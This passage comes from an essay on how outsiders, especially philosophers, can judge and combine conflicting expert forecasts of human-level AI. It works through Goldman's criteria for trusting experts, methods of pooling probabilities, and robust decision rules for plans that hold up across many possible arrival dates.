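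Philosophers have to rely mostly on other people's measurements to judge the pace of improvement and the remaining bottlenecks. They may be good at noticing a bottleneck. Fisher and Severini mention the frame problem, which philosophers have discussed for decades. It is the problem of how a machine can pick out what is relevant to a situation without going through an endless list of what isn't. But someone has to test a new model to find out whether it still has the problem. Dreyfus saw a version of this difficulty in the 1960s and was right that it was serious, but he misjudged how long it would last in chess and language.

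### Has human-level AI already arrived?

In February 2026 Nature published a comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer that it does. Two of the four authors, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they had discussed the question for a year. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" we already have artificial systems that are generally intelligent.

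The conclusion depends mostly on those standards. As Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, summarises them, general intelligence requires breadth and depth, but not perfection or the ability to do everything. Chen and colleagues object to the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost every task a human can. They want to hold machines to the standard we apply to one another, and we still consider a physicist intelligent if she can't translate Mandarin or fix a boiler.

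A few months later, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI at 2050, if it arrives this century. That is 24 years after Chen and colleagues said it was already here. Some of the gap may come from different opinions of the same systems. But Chen and colleagues could accept the panel's definition and agree that no AI yet meets it, without changing anything in their article. Two people can therefore agree on everything today's AI can do and still disagree about whether human-level AI is decades away.

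Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, think the article changed the standard for AGI. They say that AGI has historically meant robust and flexible competence, including in unfamiliar situations. They argue that high test scores don't show this competence, partly because companies train their models for the tests.

They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds succeeded even on new pictures, but this doesn't show that they could reason about people. In a more recent study, language models' ratings of the reliability of news sources often matched those of human evaluators. But when the evidence was limited, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings.

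I think the history of the term is the less important part of this reply for a planner. She needs the standard that fits her decision, whatever people meant by AGI twenty years ago.

The older definitions wouldn't settle the date of human-level AI anyway. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. An agent can have more or less of that ability, and the definition sets no threshold for human level.

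Their claim about reliability matters more. An employer can't replace a worker with a system that fails whenever a case is slightly unusual, whether or not anyone calls the system intelligent. But the reliability claim is about the systems of early 2026, and people will have to test it again on each new generation.

Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* raises a more purely philosophical objection. It traces the Nature comment to functionalism, which it takes to mean that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, but a minister drafting a law on unemployment can leave the argument to them, because the law has to deal with what machines do. A machine's inner workings matter to her only if they help predict how it will behave in untested cases. The news study helps with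 this, since a model that still gives confident answers when the evidence is weak will probably make mistakes that a careful person wouldn't.

In an interview that Slate Star Codex quoted in 2015, DeepMind co-founder Legg said that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". He was right by the standard in Nature and wrong by Marcus's, and more tests of the same systems wouldn't decide between the two standards. A philosopher can explain why, and can then ask the minister what she wants the forecast for. If it is for the law on unemployment, she will have to ask someone other than a philosopher which jobs AI can do, how reliably and at what cost.

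## How should an outsider defer when experts disagree?

Suppose a philosopher decides to defer to people who know more about AI than she does. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder by mid-2028, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI at 2050. Their definitions differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, so she still has to decide which experts to believe.

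In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether someone who remains a novice can have good grounds for trusting one of two rival experts more than the other. He calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice either has no opinions on the subject or has too little confidence in them to use them to judge the experts. Goldman compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

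Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of them, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

He also distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert knows many truths about the main questions in a field and can use them to answer new ones. In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence and who holds which view, but may be wrong about the main questions. Nobody has yet shown that they are a strong expert on when human-level AI will arrive. Many people are weak experts, and a philosopher could become one by reading.

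### Arguments and credentials

Goldman calls a claim esoteric if a novice can't check it. In the AI Futures Project's uplift model, anyone can check that growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings. But the claim that AI already makes programmers twice as fast is esoteric, and the forecast depends heavily on it. A novice can therefore follow the whole calculation and still not know whether to believe the date.

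The novice can also watch how the experts argue. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, this is a sign that the first knows more, even when the novice can't judge the answers themselves. When METR's research note criticised the AI Futures Project's earlier model, the forecasters conceded much of the criticism. By Goldman's test METR won that exchange. But conceding also reflects well on the forecasters, and a novice might have been more impressed by a forecaster who never conceded anything. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that someone is a practised debater.

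Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that those experts consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other researchers vouch for the holder's skill in the field. It doesn't help a novice choose between a professor who predicts human-level AI in 2030 and one who predicts it in 2070, since both have the doctorate. The title of superforecaster is more relevant because people earn it by forecasting accurately, but mostly on short-range questions.

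### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can check some of an expert's answers even though she couldn't have worked them out herself, because they become obvious with time. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only someone who knows astronomy can say whether the prediction is right, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can infer that the predictor knows something other people don't.

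The arrival of human-level AI will eventually be obvious, but forecasts of it will be no use by then. For now, a novice has to judge forecasters by their smaller predictions, such as those in the 2022 tournament. But someone who always expects fast progress would have scored well on the tournament's AI questions without understanding the field.

Goldman points out that a correct answer is more impressive when there were many possible answers, because a lucky guess is less likely to produce it, as with landing a spaceship on the moon. By that standard, Kokotajlo's 2021 estimate of the largest training run in 2024 counts for more than a correct yes-or-no prediction would. But people now notice his old forecasts because several came true, and when hundreds of people publish predictions, a few will look far-sighted by luck.

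In an established field, experts with proven records can vouch for their students and colleagues, so a novice can trust many people whose records she has never checked. AI forecasting has few proven long-range forecasters who could vouch for others.

### Interests

If all we know about two experts is that one has a reason to mislead us and the other doesn't, we should trust the other more. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A gap that large is a reason to check who funded a study, although the companies may have been better at picking promising drugs.

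It is less clear which way interests distort AI timelines. A company raising money benefits if investors think human-level AI is near, and a charity working on AI risk benefits if donors do. But the same company may prefer to sound less alarming when legislators are considering new rules. A professor who has spent her career on a rival method has a reason to expect today's methods to stall, and a well-known sceptic could lose his audience by changing his mind. A novice who tried to correct for all this wouldn't know how many years to add or subtract. She also couldn't safely ignore everyone with an interest, since company leaders did best in Todd's scoring.

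An outsider can learn more from people who speak against their interests, such as an executive who tells investors that human-level AI will arrive later than expected. Goldman worries most about a bias that affects a whole field. If everyone in the field wins more funding by exaggerating, a second opinion from the same field won't reveal the bias.

### Counting heads

Ten experts who expect human-level AI soon don't necessarily outweigh three who don't, because some of the ten may be repeating what others think. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, we learn nothing more by polling the followers.

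He shows this with Bayes' theorem. Let H be the claim that human-level AI will arrive by 2035, and let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it. Hearing that both believe it multiplies our odds on H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

Suppose the first expert would believe H 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Her belief triples the odds, so if we started at even odds, we should now give H a 75% chance. If a second expert who is equally good and worked separately also believes H, the odds triple again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the second expert simply copies the first, his belief doesn't change the odds, and we stay at 75%. The same is true if he copies her only some of the time, as long as he is just as likely to do it when she is wrong as when she is right.

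Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower could add information by choosing well whom to follow. If Scott Alexander is a good judge of forecasters, his decision to side with Lifland is a reason to think better of Lifland. It is weaker evidence than a forecast Alexander had built from scratch, and it adds nothing for someone who already knows how good Lifland is.

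AI forecasters draw on much of the same information, though they don't all simply repeat one person's view. Many use METR's measurements, and people who forecast on Metaculus can usually see the site's median before they enter their own figure. Goldman says a second expert adds evidence if she reached her view by a separate route, or examined the first expert's reasons critically and could have rejected them. METR's researchers took something like a separate route when they spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Brendan Halstead examined his own group's model critically and lowered its probabilities because they seemed to imply too much certainty.

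People sometimes adopt a view because of who holds it. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* describes the reaction to "Death with Dignity", an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that everyone is virtually certain to die soon. Its critic thought the essay contained few substantial arguments and couldn't imagine a similar one by anybody else having nearly as much impact. The essay was about danger rather than dates, but predictions of when human-level AI will arrive can spread in the same way. If many readers changed their minds because of who wrote it, a later survey of those readers would count Yudkowsky's opinion many times.

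### Who becomes a forecaster

Even if no specialist copies another, a field can also lean one way because people who find its arguments convincing are more likely to join it. Suppose 1,000 people read the arguments for expecting human-level AI soon, and 200 find them convincing. If 30% of those 200 go on to work on AI timelines, but only 1% of the other 800 do, the field will have 60 people who were convinced and eight who were not. In a survey, 88% of these specialists would say they expect human-level AI soon, although 80% of the people who read the arguments were not convinced.

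*Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI* quotes a related argument that experts should often give weight to widespread disagreement from people who have never engaged with their reasons. This widespread lack of engagement is itself some information, but how much depends on why people didn't engage. Someone who read the arguments carefully and went back to her old job tells us more than someone who never heard of them. And some of the 60 may have entered the field because they understood the arguments better than the rest.

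Surveys of authors at machine-learning conferences suffer less from this problem, because most people don't need a view about human-level AI to write a paper on image recognition. That is a reason to consider them alongside the specialists' forecasts, even though the survey respondents have usually thought less about dates.

### Two ways to combine three forecasts

If a novice can't choose between the experts, she can combine their estimates. Suppose three experts put the chance of human-level AI by a certain year at 1%, 40% and 80%. The plain average is (1 + 40 + 80) / 3, or about 40%.

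The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three forecasts become 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.0101, 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.667 and 0.8/0.2 = 4. Their product is about 0.0269, and the cube root of that is about 0.30. As a probability, this is 0.30/1.30, or about 23%.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this second method as averaging the experts' evidence. Evidence multiplies odds, so lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.01% takes evidence strong enough to divide the odds by about a hundred, even though the two figures are less than a percentage point apart. If the most sceptical expert made that change, the plain average would still be about 40%, but the geometric mean would fall from 23% to 6%.

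Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, explain when each method gives the right answer. The plain average is right when the forecasts describe alternative cases, only one of which is real. Suppose someone asks a question about Cambridge without saying which one she means. If the answer is "yes" with 30% probability for the English city and 80% for the one in Massachusetts, and she is equally likely to mean either, the overall probability of "yes" is 55%. Likewise, one of the three AI experts might be assuming that today's methods are sufficient, another that they need one more big idea, and the third that they need several. If the novice finds the three assumptions equally plausible, she should use the plain average of 40%. Otherwise, she should weight each forecast by how plausible she finds its assumption.

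The geometric mean makes most sense if all three experts have considered much the same evidence, have allowed for the possibility that they are wrong, and differ because each has somewhat overestimated or underestimated the strength of the evidence. With two experts, it is also exactly right if they have separate evidence and each reports the square of the odds their own evidence justifies, such as 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

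Both methods understate the combined evidence when experts have separate evidence and report it accurately. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives an example in which the best combined forecast is 2/3 if the forecasters' information overlaps heavily, but 4/5 if it overlaps little. We get the higher figure when two people start at even odds and each finds separate evidence that doubles the odds, so that their combined odds are 4 to 1, or 4/5.

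We can do the same with the three AI experts if we know the probability they all started from. We multiply their odds, then divide by the starting odds twice, so that those odds count only once.

| Method | What it assumes | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | One expert has the right picture, and each is equally likely to be that one | 40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | The experts read much the same evidence, with some error | 23% |
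| Multiplied odds, starting from 50% | Separate, accurate evidence | 3% |
| Multiplied odds, starting from 10% | Separate, accurate evidence | 69% |

The last two rows differ so much because an expert who moved from 50% to 40% found evidence against early arrival, while one who moved from 10% to 40% found evidence for it. AI forecasters share too many sources for either row to describe them well, but the rows show that we can't calculate the combined chance from the three percentages alone.

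Forecasters sometimes push a combined probability further from 50%, which they call extremizing. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that this has improved forecasts in practice, and recommends extremizing more when the experts' information overlaps less. Extremizing the probability of human-level AI by each year would lower the probabilities that are under 50% and raise those that are over 50%, which would narrow the timeline. That seems unwise when the experts use so much of the same information and still disagree by decades.

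*Average probabilities, not log odds* favors the plain average for someone who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The choice matters little there, since the plain average gives 5.5% and averaging log odds gives about 3%. It matters more for our three experts. A gap between 1% and 80% looks more like the result of conflicting views of AI than of small errors in reading the same evidence, so the plain average is probably better for them. AI Impacts' researchers did much the same when they averaged their respondents' curves.

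### The 2026 debate about deferring

*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that "there exists no neutral deferring". Its author had once thought it very unlikely that they could improve on forecasters who were smarter, better informed and had spent thousands more hours on the subject, which suggested adopting the estimate of the most trustworthy source. But choosing a source already takes judgement. Deferring to superforecasters means valuing measured accuracy, while deferring to the heads of AI companies means valuing inside information.

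The author had also considered, half jokingly, assigning each face of a die to a different forecaster, rolling it, and planning a career around the forecast of whoever came up. With our three experts, the chance of arrival averaged over all possible rolls would be 40%, the same as the plain average. But after the roll, the person would plan as if the chance were 1%, 40% or 80%, ignoring the other two experts.

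The post recommends "mindful deferring", which means working through the arguments before deciding whom to trust. It argues that blind deference leads to groupthink and weakens surveys and prediction markets, which depend on their participants' independence. Someone who has only copied a date also can't tell whether new evidence should change it. When METR reported in November that development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as before, only people who understood Kokotajlo's August forecast could start to revise it without waiting for him.

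One objection is that outsiders who reason for themselves will mostly add noise. The post's author partly agrees, writing that reasoning purely from first principles often works out worse than deferring, and that nobody really proposes learning machine learning from scratch and ignoring all existing forecasts.

An example with invented numbers shows how both sides can be right. Suppose 25 experts rely on the same trend, which gives all their dates a shared error of typically 8 years, and each also makes a separate error of typically 10 years. Averaging removes most of the separate errors but none of the shared one, so the average is typically wrong by √(8² + 10²/25), or about 8.2 years. An outsider whose own date is typically wrong by 20 years would be foolish to act on that date alone.

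But if her errors are unrelated to the experts', including her date as a 26th forecast slightly reduces the group's typical error, to about 8.0 years. If 25 such outsiders joined, and their errors were also unrelated to one another's, it would fall to about 4.6 years. If those 25 outsiders instead repeated the experts' average, the error would stay at 8.2 years, though the survey would look more reliable because it had twice as many forecasts. In practice, outsiders who have read the same forecasts and blog posts as the experts will share many of their mistakes, so the benefit of adding them is smaller.

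### The view to act on and the view to contribute

The example suggests that a philosopher should keep two forecasts. She should base her decisions on one that combines many people's views and gives her own little weight. In discussion, she is more useful if she gives the view she reached herself, with her reasons, even though it is less likely to be right. She should also say which forecast she is giving. Otherwise a reader may mistake her rough personal estimate for a considered judgement, or count the experts' opinion twice because she has repeated it.

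*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* expresses reluctance to give probabilities at all, partly because doing so seems to contribute to information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others already have. Keeping quiet avoids that, but it also makes it harder for others to find out where its author disagrees with them or whether she was right. If she publishes her reasons along with the number, readers can examine the reasons instead of copying the number.

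In the argument over philosophers, those who favour deference are right that the outsider shouldn't act on her own date, because her evidence is worse than the experts' and she would be overstepping her expertise if she were confident in it. But she still needs her own judgment to defer, as their opponents say, because she has to decide whom to include, how far their opinions depend on one another and which method of combining them fits. A philosopher may well be good at noticing that two forecasts rest on the same assumption, or that a method of averaging takes something for granted.

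Applying Goldman's criteria can still take technical knowledge. An outsider would have to understand the AI Futures Project's model to judge whether METR's objection damaged it, and she might have to ask the forecasters to find out whether two forecasts share an assumption. She can check funding and resolved predictions more easily, but those rarely help her choose between two honest experts who disagree about 2045.

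So if a student asks the philosopher for the chance of human-level AI by the year in the example, she can say it is about 40% if one of the three experts has the right picture, and about 23% if all three are misreading the same evidence. If the student would make the same decision at either figure, the philosopher doesn't have to choose between them.

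## What makes a plan hold across many timelines?

When experts disagree about the date, a planner can look for a plan that doesn't depend on which of them is right. A plan is timeline-robust if it does acceptably well for every arrival date the planner takes seriously, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them. A planner who knew the date could often choose a better one.

### Three rules for choosing a plan

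Suppose a foundation wants to make the arrival of human-level AI safer and is choosing among three plans. Under Sprint, it spends all its money on work that produces results within two years, such as testing today's models. Under Build, it spends the money on training researchers and founding an institute, which takes much longer. Under Mixed, it does some of both. The table gives invented scores for how much good each plan does, depending on when human-level AI arrives.

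| Plan | AI comes soon | In the middle | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Build | 1 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The standard rule is to choose the plan with the highest expected value, which we get by multiplying each score by the probability of that case and adding the results. If the probabilities of soon, middle and late are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, Build scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.1, against 6.0 for Mixed and 5.2 for Sprint. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Sprint comes first with 6.6, Mixed still scores 6.0, and Build falls to 4.6. Two well-informed people could easily differ this much in their probabilities, and by following the rule they would give the foundation opposite advice.

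Another rule, which doesn't use probabilities, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given case is the gap between its score and the best score any plan achieves in that case. If AI comes soon, Build scores 1 and the best plan, Sprint, scores 10, so Build's regret is 9. Under this rule the choice is Mixed, which is never more than 4 points behind the best plan.

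The foundation could also decide what score is good enough and look for a plan that reaches it in every case. If it needs at least 5, only Mixed qualifies. But the answer depends heavily on the threshold. All three plans reach 1 in every case, and none reaches 7.

By choosing Mixed, the foundation gives up 0.1 points of expected value with the first set of probabilities and 0.6 with the second. Most people would give up 0.1 points to avoid the risk of scoring 1, and many would give up 0.6. But if the foundation had good evidence of a 90% chance that AI was coming soon, with 5% for each of the other cases, Sprint's expected value would be 9.3, which is 3.3 points higher than Mixed's. The regret rule would still favour Mixed.

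If returns were proportional to spending, an even split between Sprint and Build would score 5.5, 5.5 and 6. Mixed does slightly better because the example assumes that the first part of the money spent on each kind of work does the most good. This is often true, but the result depends on it. If every pound did equal good, splitting the money could never have a higher expected value than the better of the two pure plans.

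### Robust decision making

Real planners have more than three cases to consider, and they rarely know the scores. Researchers at RAND developed a method for such problems called robust decision making (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, 2003). It is designed for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. The date of human-level AI fits this description. For example, changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's earlier model could move its forecast by two decades.

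The usual way to plan is to predict the future and then find the best response to the prediction. Robust decision making starts from the other end, with a plan, and looks for the futures in which it fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. The people involved list their goals, the actions open to them and the things they can't control or predict.
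2. Analysts build a computer model connecting these, and run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the plan's failures from its successes.
4. They compare ways of fixing those weaknesses, decide which are worth the cost, and go back to the first step with the improved plan.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, tried this on a plan it had written in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 cases up to 2030. It failed in about 120 of them, meaning it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The failures happened when rainfall fell by 10% or more, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. If any one of these conditions was missing, the plan did reasonably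 well.

The analysts then kept the agency's immediate actions the same but had it compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This reduced the failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage for dry years reduced them only slightly further, to 25, so most of the improvement came from checking and adjusting. The agency won support for the plan even from customers who doubted climate change.

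Lempert, Popper and Bankes had found something similar in their original demonstration, which looked at economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed strategy they tried did well across all the futures. The strategy that did best set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy every year to reach them, unless the cost became too high. The researchers then asked colleagues to invent surprises and tested the strategy against those too.

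The method can still use probabilities, but Lempert and colleagues suggest introducing them late, when only a few uncertainties still matter, and asking how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. For the foundation, suppose that the middle and late cases keep their ratio of 4 to 3 from the first set of probabilities, and only the chance that AI comes soon varies. Build then has the highest expected value if that chance is below about 31%, Mixed if it is between 31% and 42%, and Sprint if it is above 42%. The trustees only have to agree on which of these ranges the chance falls in. If it falls in the middle one, they give up no expected value by choosing the robust plan.

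### Trying it on AI

No one seems to have published a full analysis of this kind for AI timelines, with a computer running plans through thousands of futures. One reason may be that analysts understand aquifers much better than what a new research institute would do for AI safety. Even if a computer ran the foundation's three plans through a million cases, the scores would be based on guesses.

The think tank CFG tried a simpler version in *AI Preparedness*, which starts from five scenarios. In Plateau, progress slows. In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own improvement. In the other three, control of AI falls to a few dominant companies, two rival powers, or governments that cooperate after a serious accident. The staff judged more than forty policies for Europe against each scenario and kept twenty that did well in all five.

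Their list includes paying AI experts in government nearly as much as companies do, using AI to defend power grids and other critical infrastructure from hackers, and funding basic research on AI safety. These measures would be useful across many timelines. A government, for example, needs people who understand AI whether AI is about to improve itself or has stalled and is in wide use, and it can't hire and train them in a few weeks.

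Other items are less convincing. A single European capital market would help companies raise money in most futures, but CFG rates it as politically difficult and hard to carry out. CFG also warns that the recommendations work as a system, and that adopting only some of them may not bring even part of the benefit. If so, the plan may fail even if it suits every future of AI, because European governments usually adopt only some of the advice they receive. And because the staff judged the policies one at a time, a minister with a fixed budget can't tell from the scores which ones to drop.

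### Does "good enough" waste information?

In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend a general version of the third rule, which they call robust satisficing. We decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. They think this suits severe uncertainty better than maximising expected value, which may involve some self-deception when nobody knows the probabilities.

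The obvious objection to a rule that ignores probabilities is that it discards what we know about them, and we nearly always know something. The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, accepts that the evidence doesn't fix precise probabilities but thinks we should make our best guess. He advises us to "stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded".

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), an assessment of robust satisficing, quotes Broome and explains why people find his advice unsatisfying. A plan that is best under our best guess of the probabilities may be terrible under others that fit the evidence just as well. Build was best by a tenth of a point under the first set of probabilities, but last by a wide margin under the second. Someone who had guessed the first set and maximised would never have noticed how much depended on the guess.

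Their main worry about robust satisficing is that it may depend on unstated probabilities. Suppose the foundation raises its threshold to 7. No plan now succeeds in every case, but Build succeeds in two out of three and Sprint in only one, so Build looks more robust. But this result depends on how we divided the future. If we split "soon" into 2027, 2028 and 2029, Sprint succeeds in three of the five cases and Build in two. Counting cases treats them all as equally likely, which is itself a weak guess about probabilities.

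Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that we might avoid the problem by counting the probability distributions that fit the evidence, rather than dates, and preferring the plan that does acceptably on most of them. Exactly one date will turn out to be the true one, but some philosophers think no single distribution is, so weighing a set of distributions isn't the same as assigning probabilities to them. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade, and they think the problem is harder to avoid when we count dates.

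If we require a plan to succeed in every case, we don't have to count cases, and Mixed would still reach 5 however finely we divided the future. But a single far-fetched case can rule out a plan. If the foundation adds a case in which AI arrives next week, perhaps no plan will pass. Somebody has to decide which cases belong on the list, and it is hard to see how they could do that without some idea of how likely each case is.

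The regret rule has a separate flaw. RAND's analysts often use regret to decide whether a plan has done well enough, and Mogensen and Thorstad object that regret depends on which other plans are available. Suppose the foundation could also choose a fourth plan, Wait, which scores 0 if AI comes soon, 0 in the middle case and 18 if it comes late. Mixed is now 12 points behind the best plan in the late case. Build is never more than 9 behind, and Wait is 10 behind if AI comes soon. Adding Wait therefore switches the rule's choice from Mixed to Build, even though the foundation isn't going to choose Wait. With a fixed threshold of 5, Mixed would still be the only plan to pass.

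They have a further reason to prefer a fixed threshold for catastrophes. If a disaster were unavoidable, every plan would have zero regret even though all of them ended in disaster.

Mogensen and Thorstad come to no firm conclusion about the rule, but they mention an option that seems to answer much of the objection about wasted information. Every plan could be required to be good enough, with other considerations deciding among those that are. The foundation could first rule out any plan that might score less than 2, which removes Build, and then choose the remaining plan with the highest expected value. With the first set of probabilities it would choose Mixed, giving up 0.1 points of expected value, and with the second it would choose Sprint, giving up nothing. It would avoid the worst outcome in the table and still use what it knew about the date.

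### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord applies this way of thinking to careers and funding. In *Broad timelines* (March 2026), he argues that most of us should have wide timelines rather than short or long ones. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance of it arriving between 3 and 100 years from now.

Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. First, smart and well-informed people disagree about the date, and many of them draw on different fields that no one person can judge. To be confident in a narrow range, you would have to think it very unlikely that they see things more clearly than you do. Second, even people known for short or long timelines usually give wide forecasts. In a comparison of leading estimates from 2023, every one had an 80% range of at least 50 years. Ord suggests that it is reasonable to average the distributions of three experts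 who disagree, which applies the plain average to whole timelines.

This is a good argument against relying on a single expert, but it doesn't establish exactly how wide a range to use. Like any average, the result depends on whom we include, and someone who has examined the reasons on each side may be justified in a narrower range. The evidence can also change. METR's report on the pace of development at Anthropic came out eight months after Ord's essay, and a reader who trusted it would give more weight to the next few years than Ord did.

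Ord warns against two ways of misusing uncertainty. The first is to assume the date that suits you, as a minister may do when he hears that many dates are credible. Ord compares him to a mayor who hears there is a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait until the date becomes clearer, when it will probably be too late to do anything except react in haste.

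He thinks that governments and universities should do more to hedge against early arrival. But people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. They tend to neglect how different the world could be if AI comes in 2035. Other companies may be in the lead, unemployment may have changed public opinion, and American limits on chip exports may have pushed China into building a stronger chip industry. So he advises them to rely less on today's politicians and companies, to be open to ideas that wouldn't work now, and to avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years. He also suggests spending less time on the daily news about AI.

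He then lists kinds of work that take years to pay off but can pay off very well:

- founding a research field, an organisation or a movement
- foundational research
- writing a book or finishing a doctorate
- changing career, or rising through a government or a large organisation
- training students in AI safety or governance

Several of his examples come from his own life. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which now has more than 10,000 members who pledge part of their income to charity. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", which is now a field with hundreds of practitioners. These projects succeeded, so they show that slow work can have very large effects, but not how often it does.

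His most useful example is a calculation about whether to write another book. He used to think there wasn't enough time. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he thinks there is roughly a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive before then. If a book that comes too late is worth nothing, this risk reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth.

Suppose a slow project, such as the book, has a chance q of coming too late, while a quick alternative will be useful whatever happens. The slow project is worth choosing if its value, should it arrive in time, is more than 1/(1 − q) times that of the quick one. If q is Ord's figure of 1 in 5, the book has to be more than 1.25 times as valuable. On Kokotajlo's distribution from the start of 2026, the chance that AI would match top experts within five years was a little over half, so the book would have to be more than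 twice as valuable. If the chance were 80%, it would have to be more than five times as valuable.

Ord points out that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a slow project can pass this test even when AI will probably come first. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after they allow for timelines. But he admits that the calculation leaves out how few people work on AI safety today compared with the number who probably will later. Work done now may therefore count for more, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. Some people go further and argue that most effort should go to the case where AI comes soon.

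### When would knowing the date change the choice?

People in AI policy often complain that research on timelines rarely changes what anyone should do. Testing AI systems, getting competent people into government and writing sensible regulations all seem worthwhile whether human-level AI is five years away or twenty. If someone has to rethink their strategy whenever a company releases a new model, the strategy is probably fragile. Some people have abandoned projects that might have peaked in 2029, spent months looking for something faster, and found only worse options.

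The foundation's example seems at first to contradict this. If the trustees could learn the date before choosing, they would pick Sprint if AI was coming soon and Build otherwise. With the first set of probabilities, their average score would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.8, compared with 6.1 for the best plan chosen without knowing the date. With the second set, it would be 9.1 instead of 6.6. Knowing the date is therefore worth about 2.5 points, far more than they lost by choosing a robust plan.

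However, they only need to know whether AI is coming soon. Build is the best option in both the middle and the late case, so research that distinguished 2040 from 2060 would not help them choose.

No research can tell them even that for certain. At best it will change their probabilities, and most changes make little difference. If the chance that AI comes soon rises from 10% to 25%, Build remains the best plan. If it rises from 30% to 33%, the best plan changes from Build to Mixed, but switching gains only about 0.1 points because the two plans are almost equally good at that level. But if it rises from 30% to 50%, switching from Build to Sprint gains 1.9 points. So the complaint holds for the small revisions that people discuss at length, but not for large ones.

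Large revisions do happen, as when Kokotajlo and his colleagues brought their forecasts forward after METR's report on Anthropic. Someone who trusted these forecasters and was about to begin a three-year project would have good reason to reconsider it.

The complaint also leaves out that a robust plan depends on earlier research on timelines. We can't say that a plan works for every date worth taking seriously until we have some idea which dates those are. Fifteen years ago, a plan that needed 20 years to work would have seemed robust to most AI researchers. Probabilities also affect how much to spend. Doubling the chance that AI arrives within ten years roughly doubles how much it is worth spending on something that is useful only in that case.

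How much the date matters therefore depends on the decision. It matters most to people about to commit to something they can't easily reverse, such as a doctorate or a new institute. It matters much less to people who can change course later, as the water agency could every five years, and hardly at all to someone whose best option is the same in every case.

### Measures backed by people who disagree about the date

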